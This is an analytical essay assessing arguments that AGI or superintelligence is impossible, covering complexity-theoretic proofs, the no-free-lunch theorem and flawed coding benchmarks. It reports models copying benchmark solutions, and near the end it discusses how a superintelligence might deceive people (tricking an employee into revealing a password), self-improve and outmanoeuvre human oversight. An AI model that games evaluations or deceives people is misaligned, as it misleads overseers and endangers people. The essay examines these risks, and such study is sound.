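Rapaport points out that the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof that modelling human intelligence mathematically is impossible. They go through the known kinds of mathematical model, explain why each falls short, and conclude that no other kind will do better. To support that conclusion, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary advance would ever come. Rapaport replies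 that this is an appeal to authority, and that people could have said the same about physics before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus.

Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 restatement is closer to Rapaport's reading than their book was. They now say that people cannot obtain the required models "in practice", and that they do not think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics, either directly or with optimisation algorithms that people design. This judgement about the talents of human mathematicians might be correct, but it is unproven, and it carries less weight now that AI systems are proving major theorems.

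Human brains are also a counterexample to the idea that intelligence requires a prior model of it. Natural selection produced them by keeping the variations that worked, without predicting anything. Landgrebe and Smith reject artificial evolution as a route to AGI, arguing that nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works, but breeders changed dogs and wheat for thousands of years without such a model.

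Developers of neural networks work in a somewhat similar way. They chose a type of network and a measure of error and left the rest to training, without starting from a theory of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith describe the result as a huge implicit model, and they accept that language models are partial models of a complex system, good enough to produce mostly correct syntax. But if a trained network counts as a model, step 4 of the argument is the claim that training will never produce a good enough one, and evidence about what trained networks can do bears directly on that claim.

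### What benchmark scores can show

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Defenders of AGI often point to rising scores as evidence that machines are becoming more generally intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many scores are unreliable. Their main example is the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. To solve a problem, a model has to change the program so that it passes tests the model cannot see.

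OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not mention.

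OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that a benchmark's problems or answers were in the training data. All the leading models it examined could reproduce parts of the original human solutions or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of a problem and its solution from the task's identification number alone.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark overstated what models could do. Contamination raises scores, but tests that reject correct solutions lower them. The audit identified about 82 flawed problems out of 500, or 16%. A model that failed these and solved all the others without help from contamination would score about 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%. The audit therefore shows that the score measured ability poorly, but not whether the true figure was higher or lower.

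They also note that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and harder tasks, at its release, compared with above 70% on the older benchmark. They rightly warn that some of the gap reflects the harder tasks rather than contamination. But the 23% figure was out of date by the time they published it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

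The higher figure is not trustworthy either. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete solutions pass. That leaves about 70% sound, so a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

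Landgrebe and Smith find similar problems with other ways of evaluating AI. In some multiple-choice tests, commercial models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the test before. AI systems that grade other AI systems tend to rate longer answers higher. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these as examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

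They write that flawed benchmarks do not support the impossibility thesis, because a test's failure to measure an ability does not show that the ability is absent. They also accept that models have continued to improve, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination.

### Their prediction about unseen material

Landgrebe and Smith make a prediction that future results could refute. They expect machines to fail if researchers keep testing them on new material held out of training, because in their view machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Landgrebe and Smith think a 2025 study of reasoning models on puzzles already makes this failure obvious.

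Read literally, the prediction is already false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, far more than any training set could contain. Most long questions people type into a chatbot are sequences nobody has written before, and models often answer them well.

Read more charitably, the prediction is that machines will fail in new kinds of situations. Testing this requires defining in advance what counts as a new kind. Otherwise a defender could respond to any success by saying that the task must have resembled the training data.

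ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, comes close to a fair test. Its puzzle games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but leading AI systems scored below 1% when it was released. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on private games in September and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, though only with a special test setup.

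How a model is set up can greatly affect its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did badly on these games. Its score tripled when the company let it keep and condense its earlier reasoning as the game went on, so part of its apparent inability to handle new situations was a lack of memory.

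Landgrebe and Smith could still reply that the rules of the ARC games, though hidden, are fixed. When they discuss AlphaGo in the book, they accept that machines can outperform people in confined settings where fixed rules determine everything. A playground full of children has no such rules. The ARC results therefore count against the claim that machines cannot handle unseen material, but they do not show how well machines could handle open-ended social life.

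### Superintelligence without a full copy of the mind

Suppose Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever emulate a whole human mind, but partial models keep improving. They think the Singularity would still be impossible, because a machine trying to build a more intelligent one would at first have to persuade people to help it with a series of very complex goals, and only an AGI could do that.

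But AI companies already want better AI, and they supply the computing power, data and goals without needing to be persuaded. If automating AI research is as attractive to them as Chan and colleagues believe, a machine with poor social skills could still contribute a great deal to developing its successors.

A machine would not need every human ability to be dangerous. Landgrebe and Smith cite misunderstanding a pun as an example of how conversation machines fail, but Rapaport remarks that an AGI that failed to understand a pun "might still 'rule the world'". Simon notes that even if every computer is limited in how well it can cope with the world, some might still be better than people at many of the tasks involved in gaining power. People have that advantage over chimpanzees, even though they don't have adequate models of complex systems either.

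The argument gives some reason to doubt the more extreme pictures of superintelligence. If societies are chaotic, no machine could work out years in advance how everyone would respond to its plans. The machine would have to revise its plans as events unfolded, and its mistakes might give people a chance to notice and intervene. But people face the same uncertainty, so the machine could still win by forecasting slightly better or reacting much faster.

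Much also depends on how long machines will need human supervision. Landgrebe and Smith say that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review their output. If AI research always required such review, human reviewers would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a fast takeoff would be much less likely. But the mathematics of complex systems does not show that AI research will always require it, since a machine can test a new training method without modelling anyone's brain.

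## Van Rooij and colleagues: learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can find an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue instead, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that using machine learning to find a program that behaves like a person would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and that such a program is therefore possible.

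Their result falls between the impossibility and method versions of the no-path argument. It covers every learning method, including those not yet invented, but only when the method is used to learn human-like behaviour from examples of that behaviour.

### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and randomised algorithms

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps runs in exponential time. With n = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes n² steps in ten microseconds but needs about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and intractable if none can.

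P is the class of yes-or-no problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a computer can at least check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Every condition involves three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. Checking one choice is quick, but there are 2ⁿ choices. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems in NP are intractable, but nobody has proved it.

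A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Researchers usually show this with a reduction, a procedure that solves one problem using a solver for another. If the first problem is hard, the second must be hard too.

A randomised algorithm flips coins as it runs and may give a wrong answer. If it is right two-thirds of the time on every input, a user can run it 101 times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong less than one time in a thousand. BPP is the class of problems that such algorithms solve in polynomial time. Most researchers also believe that NP ⊄ BPP, meaning that coin flips would not make every problem in NP tractable.

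### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. Ingenia can draw examples from a probability distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Both s and b are strings of zeros and ones, and n is the length of s.

The problem that they call AI-by-Learning is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

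Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set that people might show in situation s, so |Bₛ| / |B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random looks human. The learning method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be very small, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

This is an extremely low bar. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them in any situation, so a random choice looks human 1% of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², a program succeeds if it looks human 1.01% of the time. If δ(n) is also 1/n², the learning method can fail in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts.

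Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The examples contain no errors or bias, any learning method is allowed, and a program that meets the bar is certain to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore treat the real task as at least as hard as Ingenia's.

### The theorem and its proof

Their result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. The input is a number k and a source of examples (x, y), in which x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is true, and the problem is to decide which:

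- Some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
- No program of length at most k predicts y noticeably more than half the time, however long it runs.

"Noticeably" means by more than a margin that shrinks faster than 1/nᵈ, however large d is. One such margin is 1/2^√n, which is about 10⁻³⁰ when n is 10,000.

Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, used a randomised reduction to prove that this problem is NP-hard. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore give one for every problem in NP. So the Ingenia Theorem depends on the assumption that NP ⊄ BPP.

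Suppose that somebody had a polynomial-time learning method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. There are two possible behaviours, so a random choice is right half the time. Set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method and test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
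4. If that program clearly beats one-half, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each run has some probability of producing a program that beats chance, so enough runs will almost certainly produce one. If no program of length k beats chance, no run can produce one. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which contradicts the assumption.

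The proof also shows why accepting a less accurate program does not make Ingenia's task easier. In Perfect-vs-Chance, either a perfect program exists or no program does better than chance, so finding a program that is right even 51% of the time shows that a perfect one exists.

### What they infer about AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning may work in trivially simple situations, but that scaling it up to the real world will "necessarily consume an astronomical amount of resources". They consider a human-like system astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. In their view, systems that already seem human-like are "decoys", which behave differently from people in a huge number of situations and fail rigorous tests.

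They apply the same conclusion to broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They also think that engineers could not build human-level cognition piece by piece, because an efficient way to build and combine the pieces would be an efficient way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out. Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

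One claim they dispute is that AGI is inevitable. They argue that nobody can know a search is bound to succeed unless they have an efficient procedure that provably finds what they are looking for. That is a fair demand of anyone who promises AGI. But the worry about superintelligence requires only a substantial probability of AGI, and engineers often solve problems with methods that have no guarantee of success.

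### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) thinks that the theorem is about a different problem from the one AI developers face. He points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description but can be almost any distribution in the proof, because the learning method has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The only restriction is that some polynomial-time process can generate the examples, and a program that prints gibberish meets that condition.

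The proof therefore shows that for every efficient learning method there is some distribution on which it fails. To rule out AGI this way, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that every efficient learning method fails on the distribution of human behaviour. That distribution has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy compares this with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can be satisfied at once, which is NP-hard in general. But if every condition in a particular list depends on only two variables, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. So anyone who claims that a particular list is hard has to give a reason specific to that list.

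He also rejects the claim of a lower bound. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by supplying perfect data, but also made it harder by requiring a method that works for almost any distribution. Nobody has shown that the resulting task is easier overall than learning from people.

*The subset parity learning problem* describes a puzzle that helps show why the distribution matters. One player secretly chooses some of the n positions in a string of bits. The other player sees random strings, each labelled with whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even. With n = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible secrets, and gradient-based training, the usual way to train neural networks, will almost certainly fail to learn the rule. But Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, can recover the secret from little more than 100 of the same labelled strings.

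Computer scientists call the assumptions built into a learning method its inductive bias. The design of convolutional neural networks, for instance, suits photographs. Guerzhoy grants that people may never find a good inductive bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

To repair the proof, someone would first need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Guerzhoy considers a possible shortcut, based on people's ability to carry out algorithms. Some algorithms, such as those used in cryptography, scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from inputs and outputs alone. If human behaviour includes enough of these algorithms, part of it would be unlearnable. He objects that people have limited working memory and need pen and paper for such tasks, and that the written steps would make learning easier if the data included them. People also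 mostly follow known algorithms, and the training data may contain the code for them.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. In their article, Van Rooij and Guest repeat the theorem's conclusion without answering his objection.

### Learning that has already succeeded

Guerzhoy also checks what else the proof would rule out. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. If "situation" means a photograph and "behaviour" means its label, every step of the proof stays the same, since none uses any fact about people. The proof would then show that learning to label ImageNet photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done this since 2012. It would also show that nobody could train a machine to tell bright images from dark ones.

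Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns how the difficulty of learning grows with input size, so success with photographs of one size does not refute it. But in the brightness example, the same simple rule works for images of any size. They could also reply that image classifiers do not see as people do. That may be true, but the theorem requires far less than that.

They say that existing AI systems fail to reach even this bar, which is hard to believe of language models. Suppose a model chooses the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000, and 50 of those words would sound natural. A random choice would sound natural 0.1% of the time, and a chatbot that did only slightly better could not write a readable sentence.

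If the theorem applies to human behaviour, human learning is another difficulty for it. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thinking is computation, and allow that all of it may be tractable. People learn from experience to predict others' behaviour much better than chance. This may be because they are born with brains like those of the people they predict, which gives them a suitable inductive bias. If so, the question about AI is whether engineers can find a good enough inductive bias, and the theorem does not answer it.

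### The limit on program length

The proof also depends heavily on K, the limit on the program's length. In Hirahara's "perfect" case, x and y are connected by the same kind of rule as in the parity puzzle. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the examples. The hard part is deciding whether a short program can express that rule.

Writing such a rule out in full takes about n bits, one for each position in the string, so Hirahara's hard cases arise only when K is smaller than that. Van Rooij and colleagues compare K to computer memory and remark that Ingenia can buy more. A little more memory would make the problem easy in the cases their proof relies on, and real systems have plenty. A page of text is roughly 25,000 bits, while a neural network with tens of millions of parameters, the size van Rooij and colleagues mention, stores hundreds of millions of bits.

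Some other hardness results do not need a limit on length. For example, if certain codes are unbreakable, no efficient method can learn every function that is easy to compute. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness (2025)* describes formal barriers to proving that kind of result from NP-hardness, and gets around them by also considering how many examples the learner uses. Guerzhoy's objection would still apply to any such result that concerned specially constructed data.

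### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

If P ≠ NP, then 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, but we still wouldn't know how much more. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarises the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) as the claim that the worst cases of problems like 3-SAT take exponential time. For 3-SAT, this means at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than zero.

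AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, with a proof formalised in the proof checker Lean. 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is a harder problem. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26.

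The Ingenia Theorem assumes only that NP ⊄ BPP, so it does not depend on ETH. The new algorithms do not refute that assumption, because they are still slower than polynomial time. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute ETH, but for large enough n it would still take longer than any polynomial-time algorithm. P versus NP remains open, as Popular AI (2026) also points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*.

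However, "intractable" can no longer mean "needs exponential time", even for 3-SAT. The theorem's assumption implies only that the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial. The function n^(log₂ n) grows that fast, yet for n = 100 it gives about 2 × 10¹³ steps, which a computer performing a billion steps a second would finish in under six hours. Van Rooij and Guest's comparison with the lifetime of the sun requires much faster growth, which the theorem never established. Before October 2026, a defender could have tried to derive faster growth from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, does not judge whether OpenAI's proof is correct, but notes that if it is, every lower bound that relied on ETH rests on a false hypothesis.

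The refutation doesn't make learning easier in practice. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Results about how computation grows with input size may therefore have no bearing on problems of a realistic size. This is also a problem for the Ingenia Theorem, which does not specify how complex a situation has to be before learning fails.

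### Routes that do not rely on imitating people

Even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would cover only methods whose sole information about people is examples of what they do. Ingenia can use any method within that limit, but engineers who also had detailed scans of a human brain would have information that the theorem leaves out.

Evolution produced human intelligence without human examples to copy. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if producing beings with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. His own objection to the Ingenia Theorem suggests that the general problem may instead be intractable even though the case that arose on Earth was not especially hard.

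A machine can also learn from the results of its own actions. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Developers can similarly train a model to write software by rewarding it when its programs pass tests.

Superintelligence does not have to be human-like either. AI-by-Learning counts a behaviour as correct if people might show it, even if it is a mistake. Most people who try to multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads will give up or get the answer wrong. A machine that answered correctly at once would be less human-like than one that gave up, but more capable. An AI system that behaves differently from people is therefore not necessarily less able.

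A superintelligence would need to understand people well enough to persuade or deceive them. If no machine could predict human behaviour better than chance, that would seriously limit what a superintelligence could do. But van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may predict what people do in well-circumscribed tasks, and tricking an employee into revealing a password may be one of them.

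## Kelly, Chollet and LeCun: no intelligence is general

Lucas, Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues treat human intelligence as a standard that machines cannot reach. The technology writer Kevin Kelly and the AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun reject that standard. They argue that every intelligence is specialised, including ours, and that human intelligence seems general only to humans. On this view, nobody can build an artificial general intelligence, because even human intelligence is not general.

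This is an unusual form of the impossibility version, since Kelly, Chollet and LeCun all accept that machines can outdo people at particular tasks. The impossibility of AGI would therefore not be enough to show that there is no danger.

### Kelly's five counter-claims

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium, Kelly lists five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive soon and answers each with a claim of his own.

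| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| People will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like their own | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other materials |
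| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence, with mice near the bottom and geniuses near the top, to the old idea of evolution as a ladder. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly expects hundreds of new kinds of thinking, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others.

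Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but people can compare things without one. A decathlete who beats a rival in all ten events is the better athlete, whatever weight each event gets. The definition of superintelligence likewise requires a machine to be far ahead of humans in virtually every domain, which people can judge without combining the domains into one score.

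Kelly thinks no machine will be ahead in every domain because of an engineering rule that nobody can optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised machine. But the worry is about machines that do better than people, and people aren't specialised for most of what they do. A modern phone is a compromise between many functions, yet it is a better map, calculator and answering machine than the separate devices of 1990.

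In his third counter-claim, Kelly points out that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation only if it has unlimited time and memory. A silicon copy of a brain might run far too slowly, and he thinks only tissue very like ours could think very like us at a practical speed. This is a reason to expect AIs to think differently from people, which Kelly calls their chief asset, but it is not a reason to expect them to be weak.

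Kelly asks why human intelligence could not already be at or near the maximum. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, argues that many of our limits come from biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a large brain uses a lot of energy, and nerve cells would fire at random if they were much smaller. None of these limits applies to a data centre. Computers have other limits, but Kelly's argument gives no reason to think those are near the human level.

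### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, bases his case against generality partly on the no-free-lunch theorem in his 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to the theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation in 1997, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Chollet concludes that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for many years, answers the essay passage by passage in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

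A small case shows how the theorem works. Somebody sees two flips of a coin and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of heads (H) and tails (T):

HHH, HHT, HTH, HTT, THH, THT, TTH, TTT.

One strategy is to predict that the third flip will match the second. This is right for HHH, HTT, THH and TTT, four of the eight possible sequences. Predicting a change is right for the other four. Every strategy gets four right, because each opening pair has two possible continuations and a prediction matches exactly one of them. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no strategy does better than guessing.

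The result depends on that last condition. Suppose instead that the coin is bent, so that it lands one way 90% of the time, though the player doesn't know which way. Two flips in a row then match with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Predicting a repeat is now right 82% of the time, and predicting a change only 18%. The theorem still holds, but it averages over all conceivable worlds, most of which have far less pattern than ours. In those worlds the past doesn't help predict the future, so the next coin flip would be 50-50 even after a thousand heads in a row.

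Yudkowsky uses coins to show that some methods are more general than others in a world with patterns. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A method that always predicts a 73% chance of heads is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also adapt to a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time. With a fair coin, it soon settles near 50% and loses very little by allowing for bias.

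A person is more general still. If the flips go HTTHTTHTT and so on, Laplace's rule estimates a chance of heads that approaches one in three, while a person notices the pattern and predicts almost every flip correctly.

The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumptions about the world and that no method is best for every conceivable problem, but it doesn't limit how many of the problems in our world one system could handle. It also implies that a mouse does as well as a physicist when averaged over all possible problems, even though physicists have changed the lives of mice much more than mice have changed theirs.

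### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

Chollet also argues that a mind's abilities depend on its body, upbringing and culture. He doubts that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild never properly learn a language. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had no books and little accumulated knowledge to work with. He infers that improving the brain alone cannot make an intelligence arbitrarily greater.

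Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs experience but sees no reason to assume it needs a lot. People could probably learn to steer a robot octopus from a control desk, as they learned to fly aeroplanes, although evolution prepared them for neither. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, as AlphaZero learned chess, and within three days it had surpassed everything people had worked out about the game. But Go is one of the confined, rule-bound settings that Landgrebe and Smith already concede to machines, and an AI learning to run a government could not practise by playing millions of games.

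Chollet adds that extremely intelligent people do not take over the world or solve every great problem, as they would if intelligence alone brought power. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very similar. Even the mathematician John von Neumann did not have a brain 100 times larger than average or one that ran 10,000 times faster. We can therefore learn little from the differences between people about what a much larger difference could do. Even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that does not show that humans cannot reach the Moon.

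### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known current defender of this view. He said in a December 2025 podcast that human generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In July 2026 he was still calling the G in AGI nonsense. He also argues that language models are not a route to human-level ability, but that argument does not depend on whether any intelligence is general.

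LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) that evolution shaped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival. We find walking easy and chess hard, though walking is harder for a machine. They question whether even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess. He is superb compared with other people, but a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. Bats navigate by echo, which people can't do well. We don't notice gaps like these because we have nothing to compare ourselves with.

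Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis claims only that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this, though he accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent.

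Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is certainly true. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts has to settle about 10³⁰ cases, and if the rule has no pattern, the only way to state it is to list them all. Most possible rules have no pattern, so no person or machine will ever learn them. But nobody has any use for those rules, so being unable to learn them is not much of a limitation.

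Hassabis's appeal to theory is weak too. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it intelligent. His better evidence is that people invented chess, science and the jumbo jet with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People may be specialised, but they seem to be specialised partly in learning to do new things.

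At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

### A term without an agreed meaning

A related complaint is that AGI is too vaguely defined for a claim about its arrival to be true or false. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, collect definitions from the companies that say they are building it. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead used the test of whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Mark Zuckerberg said he had no short definition. Hanna and Bender think the vagueness helps technology companies promise abundance, attract public money and avoid accountability.

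They may well be right about the companies, but people's motives for using a word don't determine what machines will be able to do. The profit test for the label doesn't measure how dangerous a system is, because a company could make $100 billion from a harmless product, and a dangerous system might never make any money.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns the complaint into mathematics. He argues that "A is an AGI" is an incomplete statement, like "A is to the left". To complete it, someone has to specify a set of tasks, how often each task comes up (μ), a measure of performance (Π) and a budget of time, memory and other resources (B). One of his conditions is breadth:

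Pr[Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here τ is a task drawn at random according to μ, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the share of failures that the definition allows. Whether a system meets the condition depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose δ is 5% and a machine passes 97% of tasks. Replacing a tenth of the mix with a task the machine always fails lowers its pass rate to 0.9 × 97%, or about 87%, so it no longer counts as an AGI.

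Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can have this effect, but his theorem covers only changes larger than δ. In the example, if the impossible task made up 1% of the new mix, the machine would still pass about 96% and remain an AGI. The proof of a further theorem, on robustness, works only if the definition allows no failures.

He also argues that no program can always tell correctly whether a given system is an AGI, and that self-improvement is therefore "ill-posed" if the AI has to certify that each successor is one. But if the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, running the system on all of them will show whether it is an AGI. Self-improvement also doesn't need such a certificate, or a proof of consistency, since an AI could test its successors on samples of tasks and keep the better ones.

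Majumdar's demand for precision is reasonable and fairly easy to meet. Someone could define the tasks as all the office work that people did in 2026, weight them by hours worked, and set the pass mark at the median worker's performance and the budget at that worker's wage. "There will be an AGI by 2035" would then be a definite claim. People who worry about losing control could instead list the skills that would make a machine dangerous and avoid the word "general".

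### Dominating without being general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who think generality is an illusion, propose that their field replace AGI as a goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. They define it as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people can do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability at all. This is very close to the definition of superintelligence. It leaves out unimportant tasks and requires the ability to learn skills rather than having them from the start, but neither difference makes such a system less worrying.

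If people are specialised, then a specialised animal took over the planet. We can't navigate by echo like a bat or remember where we buried acorns like a squirrel, but the survival of many species now depends on what we decide. Yudkowsky makes a similar point, that humans may not be smarter than octopuses in any absolute sense, but only humans have nuclear weapons. If AIs had a similar advantage over us, the worry about superintelligence would remain whether or not anyone called that advantage intelligence.

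The worry about superintelligence depends on which skills an AI has and whether one system has them all. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that an AI would need to beat people only at predicting and influencing the world. The AI could give up much of what human brains have to do, such as managing a body and getting along with a group. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, which is hard to explain if getting better at one usually means getting worse at another.

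Kelly could reply that the skills will be spread over many machines. One might excel at chemistry and another at negotiation, with none able to act on its own in every domain. That would make the world safer, and Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to beat broad ones in the market. But buyers often want a single assistant that can plan a project, write the code and deal with the suppliers. Separate systems can also work together. Kelly expects engineers to combine different kinds of thinking into "societies of mind", and a well-coordinated group of specialists could be as hard to stop as one machine.

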